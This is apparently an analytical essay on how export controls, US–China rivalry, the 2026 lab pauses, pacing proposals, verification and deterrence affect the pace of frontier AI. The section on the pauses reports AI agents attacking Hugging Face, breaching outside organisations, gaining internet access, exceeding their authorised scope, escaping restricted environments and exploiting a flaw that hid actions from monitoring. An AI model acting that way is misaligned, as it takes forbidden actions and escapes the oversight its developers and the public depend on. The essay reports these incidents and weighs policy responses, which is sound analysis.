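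Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It is hard to judge the export controls by this gap, because the rules kept changing, many chips reached China despite them, and nobody knows how well Chinese developers would have done without them. Even so, many people call the controls a failure because the gap is small.

### Four years of changing rules

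The first controls covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, and the US government repeatedly changed which chips it restricted.

| Date | US decision | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sold the H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the H800 | Nvidia sold the much slower H20 |
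| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | Sales became legal again, but Beijing discouraged them |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Approved companies could order it |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Renting many chips abroad needs US permission |

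The January rule was a large concession, because the H200 does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. The H200 is still two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold to American customers.

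Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that more Chinese companies had licences in July, but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. China's government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, even though they are short of computing power.

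Chinese companies had also been able to rent banned chips in other countries, because the older controls on sales arguably didn't cover remote access (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). Under the November rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give a Chinese company more computing power from advanced US chips than about 750 H100s or H200s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

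### What happened to Chinese computing

Outsiders have no reliable count of the AI chips in China, but estimates of training compute give an indirect picture. The figures below come from Epoch AI, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
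| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out almost three years after GPT-4 but used about a quarter as much training compute. DeepSeek's training runs grew by only 27% in a year. We would expect figures like these if the companies were short of chips, but they may also have chosen small runs partly because the resulting models are cheap to serve, and the estimates leave out compute used for experiments.

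If one company could have run all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong as a single system, doing as much arithmetic as GPT-4's training needed would have taken a day, and as much as GPT-5's would have taken three. This assumes that an H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves around 40% of that speed, which is typical. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which would need over six months to do the arithmetic of GPT-5's training. The 750 chips that a company can still rent without a licence would need seven years.

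Chinese factories can't yet make enough AI chips to fill the gap. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Huawei's output has probably risen since, but its manufacturers still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Beijing's refusal of the H200s will help Huawei find customers, but it leaves Chinese AI developers with less compute now.

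The controls have probably moved chips between countries more than they have reduced the world's supply. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Kress replied that other customers were waiting for the chips, so total revenue would not change. If she is right, developers outside China will get more compute, and the controls may slightly speed up frontier AI development in the United States.

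### How far behind Chinese models are

The average gap of seven months comes from Epoch AI, which compared the best Chinese and American models on the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

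Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly a measure of China's lag. From January to May 2026, open-weight models were four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI. That estimate favors open models, because it resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of the samples. If the open model has to score higher, the gap grows to six months. Six is probably the better figure, because the average difference was eight points, or a little over six months of progress at 15 points a year.

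The measured gap between US and Chinese models depends on the method used, because companies release models at intervals rather than continuously. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that comparing a model with the next one above it on the frontier biases the gap in one direction, while comparing it with the next one below biases it in the other, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

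Tests of hacking ability give a similar result. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

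Despite that narrowing, Chinese developers may not be able to match the newest American models quickly. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test.

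The gap also looks larger on tests that developers can't see in advance. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model solved 75% of problems in the public SWE-bench Verified test, against 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of translating programs into other languages, it scored 42% against 61%. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had claimed its model's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides more of their lead.

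Chinese developers have had to improve faster just to stay seven months behind the frontier, because the frontier has sped up. Seven months of progress at the frontier added less than five points before April 2024 and adds almost nine at today's pace, so the same gap in months now means a larger difference in ability.

### Why a small gap does not show that the controls failed

Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, and the usual substitutes for that comparison don't work well. Epoch AI's scores can't show the gap before the controls because they start in January 2023, three months after the first ban. The controls didn't affect France, where Mistral could buy any chip it could afford. Yet its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored about 135, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached that January. This shows that access to chips isn't enough, but Mistral also had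 far less money than the large Chinese technology companies.

If export controls halved Chinese developers' effective compute, the seven-month gap would, by a rough calculation, have been only three or four months without them. A tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points, so halving effective compute would lower the score by about 4.5 points, or three to four months of progress.

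The controls also cut China's chip supply by less than the rules imply. Chinese companies bought chips before each ban took effect. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Rented chips may matter even more. Jefferies' forecast for them is about five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China at their latest quarterly pace, although it may include chips for other customers in the five countries that now need licences.

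Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A developer that does this can stay close to the frontier with few chips but would have trouble moving ahead of it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American models often refuse hacking requests, which would leave fewer answers to copy.

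### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, only four months after OpenAI showed the first version of o1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That sum covers only the final run, not staff, failed experiments or buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation.

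Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell it to China until the US government banned those sales in 2023. V3 is therefore evidence that the 2022 limit was badly drawn, and we can learn little from it about what a tighter limit would have done. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The limit on links between chips influenced DeepSeek's research. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units in each H800 to manage communication, and they scheduled calculations so that chips were rarely idle while waiting for data. V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces computation. American developers use similar designs, so the controls don't fully explain DeepSeek's interest in efficiency, but few companies with unrestricted chips would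 have needed to work around the limited links.

DeepSeek's models gained about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between V3 and V3.2. By the usual conversion, that equals an almost eightfold increase in effective compute. Actual compute grew by only a quarter, so better methods would have to account for a sixfold gain. Much of that gain came from adding reasoning, which DeepSeek could do only once, and some may have come from other companies' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fake accounts to collect more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its web data contained some of those models' answers.

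DeepSeek's progress since R1 looks less dramatic. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had delayed its next major model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from spring 2026, was about five months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and more than seven on the simulated attack. But a full attempt at the attack with V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at list prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

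DeepSeek publishes its methods, so competitors with more chips can use them. If a chip shortage forced its researchers to find efficiency gains that others had missed, export controls may have slightly sped up frontier AI development while holding DeepSeek back.

### How rivalry could speed up the frontier

Governments that fear losing a race can pay for chips and factories, approve construction faster and buy AI for their armed forces. China set up a chip fund of about $47 billion in 2024 and an AI fund of about $8 billion in 2025. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres, and the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

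These sums are small beside private spending in the United States. The four Pentagon contracts together equal less than 1% of frontier developers' current annual revenue. The CHIPS grants, which take years to pay out, equal about 5% of one year's capital spending by the four largest builders. Faster permits could matter more because power is so scarce. But states and towns control many of the approvals, and their voters have lately been turning against data centres.

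Rivalry is also an argument against slowing down. If the United States leads by six months and stops for a year while China continues at the same pace, China ends up six months ahead. The argument holds only if China can keep going without the American chips it rents and the American models it learns from, and if a short lead matters. At 15 points a year, a six-month lead is 7.5 points. If automated research doubled the pace, the same lead would be 15 points, so people who expect an acceleration should fear falling behind the most.

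### Has racing changed anyone's decisions?

People who want fewer rules or more government support often cite China, so their statements are poor evidence that rivalry affects the pace of AI development. In March 2025 OpenAI cited the threat from China to argue for freedom to train on copyrighted work, which it would have wanted anyway. The same argument can support opposite policies. Jensen Huang, speaking as Nvidia's chief executive, said that banning chip sales to China would help Chinese chipmakers, while supporters of the controls said that allowing them would help Chinese AI.

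Changes of plan are better evidence, and the clearest come from competition between companies. Google had held back a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. The company opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public three months later and then merged its two main AI laboratories. A Chinese rival can have the same effect. After R1 came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the company would "pull up some releases".

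Releasing models earlier makes the public frontier jump without speeding up research. If R1 had led American developers to work faster, the ECI should have risen more steeply afterwards, but it rose at about 15 points a year both before and after R1's release. This test is crude, because a small response could have offset a slowdown from some other cause, but it shows no large effect.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This shows that OpenAI expects rivals to influence its choices, but it doesn't show that they already have.

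The US and China compete over AI, but neither government behaves as if reaching AGI first outweighs everything else, and both trade away some of their advantage for other goals. Washington agreed to sell China the H200 after a trade summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia. Beijing then turned most of the chips away to protect its own chip industry. BIS (2026), the US agency that runs the export controls, now calls the restricted products "super intelligence" chips, though they are the same chips as before. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has since suggested China might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

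### How rivalry could slow it down

The largest danger to the supply of compute is a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. A blockade could stop production without damaging the factories, since Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and stores only about 11 days' worth of natural gas. TSMC has begun making some AI chips in Arizona, but in late 2025 it still had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

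Most published estimates of the damage cover the whole economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its yearly output, and a blockade about half as much. Estimates for AI are much rougher. One of the more specific is 80,000 Hours' judgement that an invasion would destroy most of TSMC's factories. The table shows how different losses would affect total AI compute if it otherwise kept tripling every year. It sets starting compute at 1 and ignores chips that wear out.

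| Supply of new chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Half lost | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| All lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Losing half of all new chips would put AI compute about seven months behind schedule after three years. Losing all of them would put it the full three years behind, and the delay would grow while companies rebuilt the factories. Capability would probably keep rising, but more slowly, because researchers could still improve algorithms and companies could move chips from serving customers to research. China would also lose access to TSMC's chips, but its own factories might keep running, so a war could narrow the American lead while slowing both countries.

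China can also restrict rare earths, metals used in magnets and in some chipmaking equipment and materials, and it refines about 90% of the world's supply. In spring 2025 its export controls caused magnet shortages that stopped production at some car factories, but output of AI chips kept growing. In October 2025 China announced broader rules that would have required case-by-case approval of rare earths for making advanced chips. It suspended the rules the next month as part of a trade truce, and in return the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to blacklisted companies' subsidiaries.

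The threat therefore weakened a US export control without any known loss of AI chips. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of rare earth export curbs by only two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). A week later the United States restricted rented chips, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without specifying them. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

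## What pauses, laws and agreements have done to the pace

Companies and governments can also slow AI development on purpose. In March 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading developer agreed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work. The longest halt, of at least six weeks at Anthropic, is still under way.

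### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the release that OpenAI cancelled in September.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
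| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September | After two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached outside organisations during security tests | External hacking tests; riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Training of new internal models | Riskier training after several weeks |
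| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by its own agents | 1 October |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's public release, planned for October | Work on later models | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research | January 2027 at the earliest |

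OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI tightened its security, and teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI closed before resuming training. Its statement about the restart mentions reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, so pretraining may never have stopped.

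Outsiders can't yet tell how well the repairs work. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

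Anthropic's November delay is more unusual because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others.

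### Why the pauses barely show in the measurements

Even a complete industry-wide stop would be hard to see if it lasted only a few weeks. The table uses assumed normal rates of 15 points a year for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and one doubling every 3.6 months for METR's time horizon.

| Length of a complete stop | ECI points lost | Time horizon shorter by |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.5 | 7% |
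| 25 days (OpenAI's August and September pauses together) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 23% |

Losses this small are close to the differences that Epoch AI treats as ties, and well below the possible error in METR's horizons. The actual pauses stopped only some work at one company at a time, so their effect was probably smaller than the table shows. If one company stops while its closest competitor continues, the frontier may not slow.

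METR found that over a period that included the August pause, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell much faster in 2026, but the faster decline began in February, months before the company's first pause, and its pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning. These results rule out a large slowdown, but the pauses may still have delayed progress by a few weeks.

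A delay can also set progress back by less than its full length. If smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues to make algorithms three times as efficient each year, a training run that starts six weeks late will use compute about 13% more efficiently. Moving staff could slow the company more, because they may remain off capability research long after January.

Holding back a release makes public scores fall further behind the frontier without changing how fast the frontier moves. OpenAI's customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company kept developing the model's successors.

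### Proposals for a slower pace

AI company employees proposed pacing development in an open letter in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable swarm of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

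Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous systems. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study those problems. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic countries and their AI companies agree on common limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

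Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. They can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow development themselves. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in practice neither company gives evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect.

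On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extended some of this to other companies. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Those measures improve oversight but don't limit how fast a company may train models.

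On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a law with five parts. Companies would assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would accept outside tests and audits, host embedded evaluators, and wait before using a much better model to improve the next one. A public authority could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

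### How much a waiting period would slow research

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own and may lengthen that later. During the waiting period, it can use the new model for safety and security research, but not for research that makes future models more capable.

A company loses less time than the waiting period lasts, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, for example, a 14-day wait loses the company seven days, since its researchers do as much in 14 days with the old model as they would have done in seven with the new one.

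| Effect of the new model on research speed | Lost with a 14-day wait | Lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1 day | 8 days |
| 50% faster | 5 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

The rule would therefore slow development only slightly while each new model helped only a little, and more if automated research sped up sharply. It would also limit the most extreme scenario, runaway growth, which Ord showed is possible only if the time between generations keeps shrinking. If each generation had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would still allow 26.

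Developers could weaken the rule by releasing many small updates internally, none of which would count as a significant advance. An inspector would also have to check what researchers used each model for, which is one reason Amodei puts embedded evaluators first.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day version far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that Anthropic will lose control of its models after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits. Even then, the rule would delay the loss of control by only 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop on its own and warn the public, whatever its competitors do. His argument depends on how dangerous the next few generations are, but the 84-day figure overstates the delay, since research would continue during each wait.

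### The case against slowing down

Trump's main argument is the race with China. In September he rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has since said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also called for care in handling its "bad elements", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

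China is far enough behind for American companies to pause briefly, but not for them to halt for long on their own. Amodei accepts this and wants to keep chips away from China while the United States slows down. But restricting China's access to the technology makes his third step harder, which requires China to cooperate on pace. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

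Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected to Amodei's approach well before the September essay. In June 2025, he said that developers should build AI in the open if they want it to be safe, and he criticised the idea that only a few companies could be trusted with it. Openness helps outsiders find faults in a model, but it doesn't give them more time to fix those faults before a better model arrives. Huang also had a commercial interest, since slower development would probably mean fewer chip sales.

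Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support him, because both companies stopped work without an agreement. But the halts were short, and a company that expects its competitors to continue has less reason to choose a long one.

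Other critics want a slowdown but don't trust AI companies to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. He objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. A limit on every company can protect whichever one is ahead, so the conflict of interest is real even if Amodei is sincere. This conflict is also a reason to prefer the public authority in his second essay to an agreement among companies.

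### What binds a developer today

Nothing legally prevents OpenAI or Anthropic from ending a pause early. The White House accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can also change their own safety policies, and OpenAI's already has an exception that applies if a competitor makes a risky release.

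California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some company promises legally binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer can still revise its framework if it publishes and explains the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for this law separate from its main safety policy, so the law may not enforce the promises that matter most.

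The laws in New York and Illinois also focus on disclosure and oversight instead of limiting how quickly developers may improve their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Such reports could lead to more pauses by making problems public, but developers don't have to pause after filing one.

The EU AI Act gives regulators more power over frontier models. Developers whose models use more than 10²⁵ operations in training must generally assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company could still train that model in the United States and use it there for research. These laws may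 delay a release, but they do little to slow frontier development.

### A limit that several developers could share

A lasting agreement would need a limit that everyone can measure. Training compute is the obvious candidate because it depends on physical chips, but a fixed cap would constrain AI capabilities less each year as algorithms improve.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Perplexity would reflect gains from better algorithms as well as from larger training runs. But a limit based on perplexity alone would leave developers free to keep improving a finished base model through reinforcement learning.

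Developers also can't compare their current scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. If one company's tokenizer produced 30% more tokens from the same code, a model equivalent to GPT-4 would score 0.70 instead of 0.91 and would appear to have reached the range where Pachocki expects major new capabilities. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem, but developers would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

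Pachocki has not specified what monitoring would be good enough, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without those details, each company could decide for itself that it had met the condition.

### Checking that nobody cheats

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify limits on training. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and an inspector could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a secret stock.

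Chipmaking is concentrated at TSMC, which makes that last step easier, but China's own factories would also need inspections. Chips that companies already own are harder to track.

The largest training runs are difficult to hide because they need so much electricity, but runs on the scale of older models are much easier to conceal. Matching GPT-5's training in about six months could take 10,000 H200s, which would draw only about 15 megawatts, including cooling. A single AI campus can use hundreds of times as much, so a 15-megawatt project could pass for an ordinary data centre. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of enforcing a limit near the current frontier than a lower one that required countries to return to smaller training runs.

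### When two rivals would keep a halt

Two governments may fail to keep a joint halt even if both prefer one. The numbers in the table are invented. The first in each pair is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

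Verification can change the result. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of finding a secret project early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheater caught in time gets 1 instead of 5, so cheating is worth 5 − 4p on average. That is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if p is above one half. If winning alone were worth 9, inspectors would have to catch more than three quarters of cheaters in time. Faster AI research makes this harder, because a secret project needs less time to gain a large lead.

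The result also depends on how dangerous the governments think the technology is. If both believed that the winner would probably lose control of its own AI, racing alone might be worth only 2. Each would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, even without inspectors. But either would still race if it expected the other to, so they would need some reason to trust each other.

### The US–China dialogue

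The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about halting its development. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to discuss the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set the next exchange for November or earlier. On 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the countries also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

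Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The agreement concerns military use of AI, so it would not slow development even if both sides kept to it.

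The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. In the same article, the former US official Chris McGuire said that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

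Such a channel could still make a later agreement easier by giving officials practice in sharing sensitive information. It could also stop one country from mistaking an accident with an AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it doesn't limit development or provide a way to check whether countries are complying with a limit.

### Deterrence instead of trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way for states to restrain their rivals without an agreement. It argues that a state close to controlling superintelligence would threaten every other state, so rivals would sabotage its AI projects, first through covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to gain a decisive lead. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy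 of mutual assured destruction.

In the payoff table, sabotage would reduce the reward for racing alone, much as inspections do. But a rival would have to both discover the project and stop it. If it had a 70% chance of discovering the project in time and a 60% chance of then stopping it, the combined chance would be 42%, below the 50% needed with the first set of numbers.

Detecting advances may be the harder part. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence agencies could miss important advances or see threats that don't exist. They can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. For example, DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors even though the company had published many of its methods.

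Critics at RAND, including Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a state striking before its rival finishes an AI system. A government with poor information might attack too early, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. If leaders thought their rival would be too afraid to attack, the threat would not deter them.

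Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states will have reasons to sabotage one another whether or not anyone adopts the strategy. They think clear warnings and better communication would make this less dangerous. Even if they are right about the incentive, states might not agree on how much progress justifies an attack. If a state would attack only when a rival neared superintelligence, deterrence might prevent a final sprint without slowing development in the years before it.

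## What earlier plateaus and accelerations suggest

A government can slow a technology just by ending research funding. Britain did this to AI in the 1970s, and many histories call the years that followed the first "AI winter". A second winter began in the late 1980s, when companies and governments lost faith in the leading method of the time. Chips, airliners and nuclear power have also levelled off in some respect, each for a different main reason, so comparing them helps to separate technical limits from the effects of money and politics.

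### The Lighthill report

In 1971 the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he thought computers had helped factory automation and the study of the brain, but he saw little value in the work meant to join the two into a science of intelligent machines.

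Many AI programs of the time searched through possible sequences of steps. If a program has ten choices at every step, looking three steps further ahead takes a thousand times as much computation. One of Lighthill's objections was that in automatic theorem proving, this growth quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers.

The objection was sound, but the funding decision didn't rest on it alone. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council had steered Lighthill before he wrote his supposedly independent report. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh.

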